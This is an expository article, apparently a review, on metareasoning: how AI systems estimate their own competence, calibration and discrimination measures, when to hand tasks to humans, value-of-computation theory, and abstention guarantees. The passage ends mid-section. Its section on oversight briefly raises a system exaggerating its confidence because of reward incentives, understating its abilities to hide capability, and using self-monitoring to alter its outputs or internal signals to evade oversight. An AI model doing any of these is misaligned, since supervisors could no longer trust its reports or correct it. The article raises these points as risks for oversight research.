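# Metareasoning and whether AI systems can know the limits of their own competence

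## What it means for a system to know its own limits

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. A chess program does it when it stops searching because another second of thought is unlikely to change its move. A delivery robot does it when it calls an operator before trying a crossing it may not manage. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s, mostly because computing time was scarce. It matters now because AI systems write software, answer medical questions and drive cars, and the people responsible for them cannot check every output. A system that gave accurate odds of its own success would let those people concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail. Researchers can measure whether a system's odds are accurate.

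### Object level and metalevel

The usual model comes from psychology, where Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens in 1990 divided thinking into an object level, which carries out the task, and a metalevel, which supervises it. Monitoring, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarises the model, carries information up to the metalevel about how the task is going. Control carries decisions back down, such as whether to keep searching one's memory or give up. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), a review of research on human reasoning, gives the example of a visitor using the Paris Metro. Reading the map and planning the route are object-level work. The visitor's doubt about having memorised the right station is monitoring, and asking another passenger is control.

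For machines, Cox and Raja's *Metareasoning* adds a ground level, where the system acts on the world, beneath the object level and the metalevel. The most basic metalevel decision in their scheme is whether to act now or think longer.

A system can monitor its own accuracy without using that information to control what it does. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 large language models 524 test items and, after most answers, asked each model whether to keep or withdraw its answer. A model with working control should withdraw its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Eight models clearly did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, with a withdrawal rate 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Five others kept nearly everything, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct.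 Cacioli interprets the five models that kept nearly everything as cases of monitoring without control. The data are consistent with that interpretation, but also with those models having no usable monitoring, since the test records only what a model did with its answer.

Some researchers hold that monitoring is of little use without control. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) treats monitoring as useful only when it is coupled to control, and Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, include this coupling in their definition, which excludes any signal that nothing can act on. For oversight, this view should also allow for control outside the system, because a human supervisor can act on a confidence figure that the system ignores.

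Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, but AI researchers use the word loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found the term applied to everything from confidence scores to revising a draft answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly suggests asking of each finding what the system monitors, how anyone knows that it does, and whether the result guides what the system does next.

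### Competence, and when to estimate it

Competence is the probability that a given system succeeds at a given task under given conditions, so the number has no meaning unless the task and conditions are specified. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a driverless doughnut truck that must reach its customer without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. A statement of the truck's competence must specify the road network, the range (for example, 80 km), the load, the top speed and the temperatures at which the roadside sensors work. It must also define success, including whether a late delivery with crushed doughnuts counts.

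Designers cannot foresee every condition. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe a car that its developers at first let drive itself only on highways, by day and in clear weather. They warn that even cautious developers can overestimate a system's abilities after early testing.

Part of the robotics literature uses "competence" in a narrower sense. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) defines a system's competence for an action as the optimal level of autonomy for taking that action, given perfect knowledge of how its human supervisor responds. Under this definition, a nervous supervisor who keeps overriding a capable robot lowers the robot's competence. Competence therefore depends on both the human and the machine, and it can differ a good deal from the machine's chance of success.

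A self-assessment is a system's own estimate of its competence on a task. The system can make this estimate before attempting the task (in-advance confidence) or after producing an answer (after-the-fact confidence). People make both kinds of estimate. Ackerman and Thompson distinguish an initial judgement that a problem is solvable from final confidence in the solution. The difference matters most when a failed attempt does damage. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that in such situations one has to know when not to act, and an estimate made after the attempt comes too late for that.

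Confidence in advance is also hard to isolate. A model that reasons at length before replying may solve a short task in its hidden reasoning and then report confidence in a finished answer. Barkan and colleagues addressed this by setting the reasoning allowance to zero in their single-step tests. On long tasks, a system can also revise its estimate partway through.

### Calibration and discrimination

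A system that estimates a 70% chance of success on a task and then fails may still have estimated correctly. One outcome gives very little evidence about whether the estimate was accurate, so every measure of self-assessment uses results from many tasks.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Of all the tasks to which a calibrated system assigns 70%, it solves about 70%. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the tasks into groups of similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

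ECE = Σ (n / N) × |success rate − average confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, where n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total number of tasks. A value of zero means perfect calibration. Plotting each group's success rate against its confidence gives a reliability diagram. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence.

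Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one success and one failure are drawn at random, the success had the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving every confidence a system reports leaves its AUROC unchanged but can ruin its calibration.

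The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over tasks. Lower scores are better. A stated probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be useless. A system that solves half its tasks and reports 50% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its reports don't help a supervisor decide which tasks to take away from it.

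### The decision to hand over

Handing over means passing a task to a human or another system instead of acting. Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure loses 9 and handing over scores 0. If the true chance of success is p, acting scores on average p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9. That is positive only when p is above 0.9, so the system should act above that threshold and hand over below it.

Suppose the system reports a 95% chance of success when its true chance is 60%. If the report were accurate, the system would gain an average of half a point per task. Instead, over a hundred tasks it gains 60 points from its successes and loses 360 on its failures, an average loss of 3 points per task. Underconfidence also lowers the score, though by less in this example. A system that succeeds 95% of the time but reports 80% hands over every task and forgoes an average gain of half a point on each.

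The confidence threshold for acting depends on the stakes, and anyone can set it by choosing the penalty for an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the general rule for tests that score "I don't know" as zero. Deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t. A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1, and a 90% threshold needs the 9 used above. Handing a decision to a person usually takes some of their time, however. If each hand-over loses 1 point and the error penalty stays at 9, acting becomes the better choice above 80%.

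Three hypothetical systems, each of which solves half its tasks, show how the measures apply to this decision. The flat system has a 50% chance of solving every task. The sharp and timid systems both solve 95% of the easy half of their tasks and 5% of the hard half, and they differ only in what they report.

| System | Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Average points per task, acting above 90% |
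|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sharp | 95% on easy tasks, 5% on hard ones | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Timid | 60% on easy tasks, 40% on hard ones | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0 |

The timid system has by far the worst ECE and earns nothing, because it never reports more than 90%. But a supervisor with a record of its results would notice that "60%" means 95% in practice. After relabelling the scale, the supervisor would earn as much as with the sharp system, though relabelling would not help with the flat one.

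Real systems show the same pattern. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared ways of deciding which of a model's answers could be released without human review. The model's written confidence scores had a low ECE of 0.07 but an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than chance. A probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. When 95% of the released answers had to be correct, using the probe allowed 62% of all answers to be released, while using the written scores allowed none. A standard rescaling then cut the probe's ECE to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers. These results come from one small model answering mostly reading-comprehension questions, so they are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the mismatch between the two measures is more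 general. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC was low or close to zero, especially for confidence that models put into words.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should take priority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* rates AUROC, a measure of discrimination, as harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because the confidence numbers models report are often on the wrong scale. Discrimination seems more important for deciding when to hand a task over, since a supervisor can use past results to correct the scale but not the ranking. Calibration still matters, because a 90% threshold is meaningless until someone has corrected the scale, which requires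 graded results from the same kind of task.

### Four lines of research

Research on these questions developed in four areas. Bounded-rationality metareasoning treats thinking as an action that uses time and other resources. It studies when a computation's expected benefit to the decision outweighs the resources it uses, a difference called the value of computation. Introspective planning gives a robot's planner a model of its own competence or uncertainty. The systems of Basich and colleagues, for example, learn how much autonomy to take from human approvals and overrides. Selective prediction studies classifiers that can abstain, and the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases answered and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Research on the self-knowledge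 of language models tests whether a model can predict which questions it will get right and, more recently, which long tasks it will finish.

### What oversight requires

A supervisor can rely on a system's self-assessment only if it separates successes from failures, stays accurate when conditions change, and is not biased by what the system gains from the report.

A model must be very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones before it can withhold the wrong ones without losing many right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual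 questions, it still had to withhold about 28%. The loss became negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

Even a good score can become less reliable when conditions change, because a supervisor sets the threshold on old cases and applies it to new ones. Alves and Vermeersch tested their probe on six collections of questions that were not used to train it. Its ranking held up fairly well, with AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.83, but the share of answers it could release at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%. Those results used a threshold chosen afresh on the new questions, which a supervisor in the field may not be able to do. Some of the fall reflects harder questions, since the model's own accuracy dropped from 81% to 65%.

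The problem with gain is that the supervisor and the system may face different payoffs. In the hand-over example, the supervisor bears the loss of 9. Suppose that training gives the system 1 point for a success and 0 for anything else, including a hand-over. Reporting a chance of success above 90% then never lowers the system's score, even on a nearly hopeless task, and occasionally raises it. Much real testing uses similar scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists ten widely used benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. A system can also have an incentive to understate its chances if it would benefit from hiding what it can do. Liu and colleagues add that better self-monitoring might help a system alter its outputs or internal signals to evade oversight.

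Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, give a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate. This removes the reason to exaggerate as long as the report has no other consequences for the system. Under a hand-over rule, the report also decides whether the system gets to act, so the system may still have a reason to exaggerate.

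## The theory of when more thinking is worth its cost

The hand-over rule in the previous section has a system either act or ask a person. Usually the system can also think for longer before choosing. More thought may improve the choice, but it takes time and computing power, and the situation may get worse in the meantime. Decision theorists and computer scientists have worked out how an ideal agent (a system that chooses actions) would decide whether to keep thinking. It would estimate how much more thought is likely to improve its choice, and that estimate is a form of self-assessment.

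### From bounded rationality to the cost of inference

In classical decision theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory leaves out the work of finding that action. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the example of a chess program that is sure to find the correct move eventually, but could need 10<sup>50</sup> times as long as it has. The economist Herbert Simon had objected that real decision-makers have limited time and powers of deliberation, and proposed the study of bounded rationality. He mostly studied agents that "satisfice", or deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset standard. Satisficing describes many real people and organisations fairly well, but it gives no general rule for how long an agent ought to think.

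The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I follows the axioms of decision theory whatever the reasoning costs, while Type II maximises expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. In 1968 Good proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits Matheson with reaching the same idea independently that year, using Howard's theory of what a decision-maker should pay for information. Computation resembles buying information, except that the agent already has all the facts it needs and spends resources working out what follows from them.

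Eric Horvitz developed the idea for AI systems that advise doctors. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he split the value of running a program into the value of the action it recommends and the value lost to the reasoning itself. In a medical system, that loss includes the delay to the patient and can include the doctor's difficulty in understanding the reasons for the recommendation.

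Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied this to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, any delay in putting her on a ventilator risks cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, the ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The right decision is to ventilate when the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. A program can calculate that probability from a large network of medical knowledge, but an exact calculation may take too long, so the program refines an estimate step by step. Another minute of refinement helps only if it might move the estimate across the threshold. To judge that, the program has to predict how far another minute of computing is likely to move its own estimate.

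### The value of a computation

Most later work uses the formulation that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose after computing, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the cost of computing:

VOC = E[value of the best option after computing] − value of the best option now − cost

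Suppose an agent must choose between two options, each valued by its chance of success. Option A has a value of 0.50. Option B has an estimated value of 0.45, and a computation would move that estimate to either 0.75 or 0.15, with equal probability. Without computing, the agent should choose A and expect 0.50. If it computes, it switches to B if the estimate rises to 0.75 and stays with A if it falls to 0.15. On average it gets (0.75 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.625, a gain of 0.125. If computing itself lowers the chance of success by 0.05, the net gain is 0.075 and the agent should compute.

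The whole gain comes from the chance that the agent changes its choice. A computation that moved B to 0.49 or 0.41 would be worthless, because the agent would choose A either way.

Now add a human who would do the task with a 0.70 chance of success. Handing over at once yields 0.70. If the agent computes first, it acts on B half the time at 0.75 and hands over the other half at 0.70, for an average of 0.725. The gain has shrunk to 0.025, which is less than the cost, so the agent should hand over immediately. A less able human changes the answer again:

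| Human's chance of success | Best choice without computing | Average after computing | Net value of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human available | 0.50 (option A) | 0.625 | +0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 (hand over) | 0.675 | +0.025 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 (hand over) | 0.725 | −0.025 |

Below 0.65, the agent should think first and hand over only if the result is bad, while above 0.65 thinking wastes effort. The agent's competence is the same in every row of the table, so a system that knew only its own chances of success could not make this decision. It also needs an estimate of how well the person would do, which Basich and colleagues' robots partly learn from approvals and overrides.

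The amount of uncertainty a computation removes is easier to calculate than the computation's value, but it can be a poor substitute. For example, finding out which of two nearly equal options is better may remove a lot of uncertainty but barely improve the decision. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that in some problems the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the best one. The two measures coincide when the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. More generally, information sets an upper limit on value, so a computation that reveals very little about what matters to the decision cannot improve it much.

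### Looking one step ahead

The formula treats a computation as a single event, but thinking usually takes many steps, and one step may be useful only because of the steps that follow. An exact calculation would have to cover every sequence of later computations. Russell and Wefald simplified this by evaluating each step as though it were the last before acting, which researchers call the myopic approximation.

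In Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), a program that chose its search steps using the single-step assumption soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello. The two programs judged positions with the same formula, and the winner examined significantly fewer of them. But Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption is untenable in general.

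*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) shows how the myopic rule can stop too early, using the example of an emergency manager who runs tornado simulations to decide which cities to evacuate. The manager loses 1 point for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so evacuation is the better choice whenever the chance of heavy damage is above 5%. Before any simulation, the manager puts that chance at 10% and would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, where both choices have the same expected loss. A single simulation therefore cannot improve the decision, and its value under the myopic rule is zero. But two reassuring simulations lower the chance to 3.3%, and leaving the city alone then has an expected loss of 0.67 points instead of 1. The manager will get two reassuring results about 86% of the time, so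 the pair is worth about 0.29 points. If each simulation carried even a small penalty, a myopic manager would never run the first one.

The myopic rule is optimal when each extra computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Otherwise it can stop too early, but Hay and colleagues proved that it never continues when the best possible policy would stop. A system that used the rule to decide when to hand over tasks would therefore sometimes hand over tasks that it could have solved with more computation.

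### Deciding when to interrupt an algorithm

Many programs improve their answer gradually, so the main decision is when to stop them. Dean and Boddy named these anytime algorithms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). A user can interrupt them at any point and get an answer whose usefulness depends on how long they have run. For example, a route planner can start with a crude route and keep shortening it.

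To choose a stopping time, a controller needs a forecast of how the answer will improve. Traditionally, this is a performance profile, which gives the quality of an algorithm's answers as a function of running time, usually based on past runs. The simplest controllers use the profile to fix a stopping time in advance. Zilberstein and Russell, among others, had the controller monitor progress and revise the stopping time during the run, which works better when a run goes unusually well or badly. In *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001), Hansen and Zilberstein added the overhead of checking progress to the calculation and looked more than one step ahead.

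Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein list several weaknesses of performance profiles in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018). Building a profile can require solving more than a thousand problems to completion, and engineers have to rebuild it whenever the algorithm, the problem or the computer changes. Because a profile averages over many problems, it may be wrong about the one at hand. Engineers also have to guess which problems the system will face in use when they choose the ones to build the profile from.

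Their alternative controller uses no profile and instead fits a curve to the progress on the current problem and extrapolates. They tested it on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, with 50 to 90 cities and a penalty for time. When the controller used the whole projected curve, it lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the achievable utility, against 1.8% to 3.7% for a controller using profiles. When it used only the next step, it lost 14% to 37%, against 34% to 57% for the equivalent controller with profiles. How far ahead the controller looked mattered much more than where its forecast came from. Progress on these problems includes stretches with little or no improvement, and a one-step controller stops at the first of them.

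### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues formalized the general problem by treating thought as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. In the metalevel version, the state is the list of results from the agent's computations so far. The agent can run another computation, which reduces its reward by c, or stop and receive the estimated value of its best option. Handing over can easily be added as another option when it stops.

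In this model, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the worked example, knowing B's true value would be worth 0.125. If the agent instead had many less conclusive computations available, each with a cost of 0.05, the best policy would run at most 2.5 of them on average.

Individual cases can run much longer than the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal chance. The agent tests the uncertain option by simulation. If simulated successes and failures keep balancing out, the agent keeps returning to its initial uncertainty, and another simulation is still worth running if it takes little enough computation. Hay and colleagues use this case to show that an agent should sometimes put more computation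 into a decision than the decision is worth. The agent can't recover the computation it has already used, so it should consider only the computations still to come. An overseer who wants a firm limit on thinking time therefore has to impose one.

The theory also improved a Go program. Go programs of the time chose moves by simulating many games, and they used a rule designed for gambling machines to choose which moves to simulate. Every trial on a gambling machine has a real payoff, so a gambler has reason to avoid machines that look bad. A simulated game takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad. The gambling rule therefore leads to too few simulations of moves that look poor but are worth checking again, and it doesn't determine when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues replaced the rule at the first move of each simulation with an estimate of the value of information.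 They also made the program stop early when that value was low and save the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original.

Because exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, Callaway and colleagues had a program learn an approximate one. The benefit of a computation lies between the myopic estimate and the value of perfect information. Their method estimates it with a weighted mixture of those two quantities and the value of perfect information about only the matters the computation concerns. It then subtracts a penalty for computing, and finds the best weights by trial and error. On problems with two to five uncertain options, the learned policy achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, compared with about 91% for the myopic rule and about 88% for a general-purpose neural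 network after more than 200,000 practice episodes.

These were small artificial problems, chosen partly because the researchers could calculate the best policy for comparison. On their planning problems, they could do so only for plans of two or three steps, because the calculation for longer plans would have taken more than six hours.

### Why exact metareasoning is out of reach

In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three basic versions of the metareasoning problem are NP-hard. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

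One of the three problems is how to divide time between tasks. A newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the routes of its delivery trucks in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the entire plan because the third city yields its large saving only after many hours of computing. Finding the best plan amounts to packing a knapsack with items of different sizes and values, which is a well-known hard problem. It becomes easy if each hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often break this condition, since many have a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

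In another version of the problem, the agent must choose which option to examine. Suppose a robot can dig for gold at one site, silver at a second or copper at a third, or not dig at all, and has time to test only some of the sites first. In this example, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, because only gold could beat silver. If it finds none, it should test for copper, which is more likely to be there than gold and still better than not digging. The best second test depends on the first result, and the number of possible sequences to plan for grows quickly. The problem is NP-hard even when each option allows only one test with two possible results. The remaining version, in which an agent chooses tests to find out what state the world is in, is even harder in general.

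These worst-case results rule out a fast method that is always optimal, but good approximations can still exist, as the experiments of Callaway and colleagues suggest. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that, for a broad class of planning problems, deciding optimally when to think is at most polynomially harder than planning itself. This helps little in practice because the proof relies on running the planner to completion and recording every step, and by then the agent has already done the thinking it was trying to ration.

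Lin's analysis also faces an old objection. If metareasoning takes time, the agent must decide how much time to give it, and that decision takes time too, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) rejects metareasoning as a complete account of limited rationality, partly because evaluating the resources that thinking uses also takes resources, which the account should include.

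The usual reply is to optimise the agent's whole program instead of each decision. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program that could run on its hardware, in the environments it will face. The designer compares programs in advance, so the running program doesn't have to work out whether its own metareasoning is worth the time. The forum post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* explains that, with unlimited computing power, the best policy is to choose the best action in every situation. When computation takes time, the best policy may not do this. For example, a driver who works out the best turn at every junction may arrive later than one who follows a crude rule.

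Russell and Subramanian built programs with this property for a simple model of a mail-sorting facility. The approach stops the regress, but it requires the designer to know what the program will face. In practice, designers do most of the metareasoning beforehand and give the program a rule that needs little computation. In the tornado scenario, the learned rule took one to three milliseconds to pick the next simulation, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes. The rule produced better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, even after Callaway and colleagues counted its running time against it.

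### Rewarding language models for economical reasoning

Language models face the same trade-off when they write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Each extra token (a word or piece of a word) costs money and time, and many questions do not need it. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward:

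reward = log P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(correct answer, given the question alone) − γ × number of tokens

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for each token. For each training question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept the chains that earned above-average reward for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

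They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning whenever the answer is right, regardless of the reasoning's length. With Llama 3.2 3B, the new reward cut average reasoning length from 223 to 171 tokens and raised accuracy from 47.4% to 50.1%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning fell from 215 to 146 tokens and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. Both accuracy gains are within the margin of error, so the results support only the conclusion that the models reasoned less without getting worse.

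A model that reasons less on every question has not learned metareasoning, so De Sabbata and colleagues also separated the questions the model could answer without reasoning (easy) from those it could not (hard). With the new reward, the 3B model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. On the 8B model, the difference was 36% under both methods, so the new reward shortened the reasoning on easy and hard questions alike without making the model better at distinguishing them. The ordinary chat-tuned versions of both models showed a difference of less than 1%.

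On a separate test of general knowledge not used in training, the reward still reduced reasoning by 28% to 36% compared with STaR. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% on the 3B model and fell from 40.2% to 36.4% on the 8B model. De Sabbata and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar, and the margins of error overlap. But the fall of nearly four points is consistent with the larger model having learned to stop too early on unfamiliar questions, and ruling that out would require a bigger test.

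The reward also differs from the original theory in using the logarithm of a probability, which by Tuisov's result measures information and may not track better decisions. Reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01 earns 2.3 before the token penalty, although the model will almost certainly still answer wrongly, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 earns only 0.4, although that may turn a wrong answer into a right one. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest discarding chains that end in a wrong answer where answers can be checked, which would remove much of this problem.

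Developers have since tried several other ways to adjust reasoning effort. De Sabbata and colleagues, in a later revision of their paper, describe work by Arora and Zanette (2025), who shortened models' reasoning on mathematics by adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in 2025, lets the user set the amount of reasoning. Other developers send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. The user makes the metalevel decision when setting a budget, a separate program makes it when routing questions, and a trained reward builds it into the model's behavior.

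A model trained this way may stop reasoning at the right moment, but it never outputs an estimate of what more reasoning would gain, so a supervisor has no number to check. Rewards for calibrated confidence, which a later section covers, train the model to output a number that a supervisor can check.

### When the agent is wrong about its own thinking

All these calculations use the agent's own forecast of what a computation will do. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes an exact model of the agent's computations, and Lin's theorems assume that the planner's behaviour is known in advance. These assumptions are reasonable for a route planner with a thousand recorded runs, but much less so for a language model starting an unfamiliar task.

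The agent in the earlier example, choosing between A, worth 0.50, and B, worth an estimated 0.45, expects a net gain of 0.075 from computing. If the computation is in fact uninformative and the agent notices this, it ignores the result, chooses A, and loses only the 0.05 deducted for computing. If it believes the result, it loses more. Half the time the computation gives B a value of 0.75, and the agent switches to B, which is really still worth 0.45. It then averages 0.475, or 0.425 after the deduction, so it loses 0.075 instead of gaining that much.

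Tuisov gives the standard proof that a computation can never make a decision worse in expectation, leaving aside the time and computing power it uses, because the agent is free to ignore the result. The proof assumes that the agent knows how reliable the result is. An agent that overrates its own reasoning has no reason to ignore a bad result, so more thinking can make its decisions worse.

The damage is greater when a capable person is available. If a human would succeed 60% of the time, the agent in the example calculates that it should think first, with an expected net value of 0.625. If its computation is worthless, it acts on B half the time and hands over the other half, for an expected net value of 0.475. Handing over at once would have given it 0.60. The agent loses 0.125 by wrongly trusting its own thinking, mostly because its judgement replaces the person's better judgement.

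An imperfect computation can still be worth running. Suppose it gives the true value of B some of the time and a random report otherwise. With no human available, it is worth running if the report is genuine more than half the time. The agent cannot discover this rate by observing its own computations, because even a worthless one would report 0.75 half the time and 0.15 the other half, exactly as the agent's self-model predicts. To expose the error, someone has to compare each report with how B turned out.

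## Mathematical guarantees for systems that abstain or ask for help

A supervisor can use a record of graded outcomes to catch a system's mistakes about itself and, under the right assumptions, to prove claims about how often the system will go wrong in future. Statisticians and learning theorists have found several such proofs for systems that can decline to answer. The proofs differ mainly in what someone has to know before the system starts work.

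### Chow's reject rule

The oldest result is C. K. Chow's 1970 rule, which assumes a penalty of 1 for an error and d for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore abstain when the expected penalty of its best answer exceeds d, which happens when p is below 1 − d.

Suppose d is 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8, and the best answers for three images have probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60. The rule answers the first two and abstains on the third, for an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40. Answering all three or abstaining on all three would give an expected loss of 0.60. The hand-over rule from the first section, with its threshold of 0.9, is Chow's rule with d equal to 0.1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a general version in which d can vary from case to case, for example because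 a specialist's time is scarcer at night.

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only needs to know which side of the threshold the true probability is on. With d at 0.2, it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold. But an overconfident classifier can still choose the wrong side. If it gave the third image a probability of 0.85, it would answer all three and gain nothing from the option to abstain.

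### Limiting the error rate among the answers given

Chow's rule also requires a numerical penalty for errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting this penalty for a self-driving system that may hand control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with one that caps the error rate among the answers given and then answers as many cases as the cap allows.

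In the terms defined earlier, this means capping selective risk and maximising coverage. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. Its errors are 1.6% of all cases, and some guarantees limit that figure instead.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method starts with a trained classifier, a confidence score for each answer, and a set of labelled examples kept out of training. It sorts the examples by confidence and searches for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate below a target. At each threshold it tries, it counts the errors among the examples above the threshold and calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. If this upper limit is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which lets more answers through. If not, it tries a higher one. Certifying an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence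 takes about 300 accepted examples without an error, even for one threshold fixed in advance.

One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. For a target of 1% error with 99.9% confidence, the method answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96%. The measured error stayed within the guaranteed limit for all six targets tested. On ImageNet, a harder collection, the method answered almost 60% of images, with a guarantee that the right label would be among the network's top five guesses for 98% of those.

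The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but coverage depends on how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The flat system in the first section reports 50% on every task, so a threshold accepts either all of its answers or none, and with a 5% error target it accepts none. The guarantee also assumes that the labelled examples and the future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution.

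### Answering only when the surviving hypotheses agree

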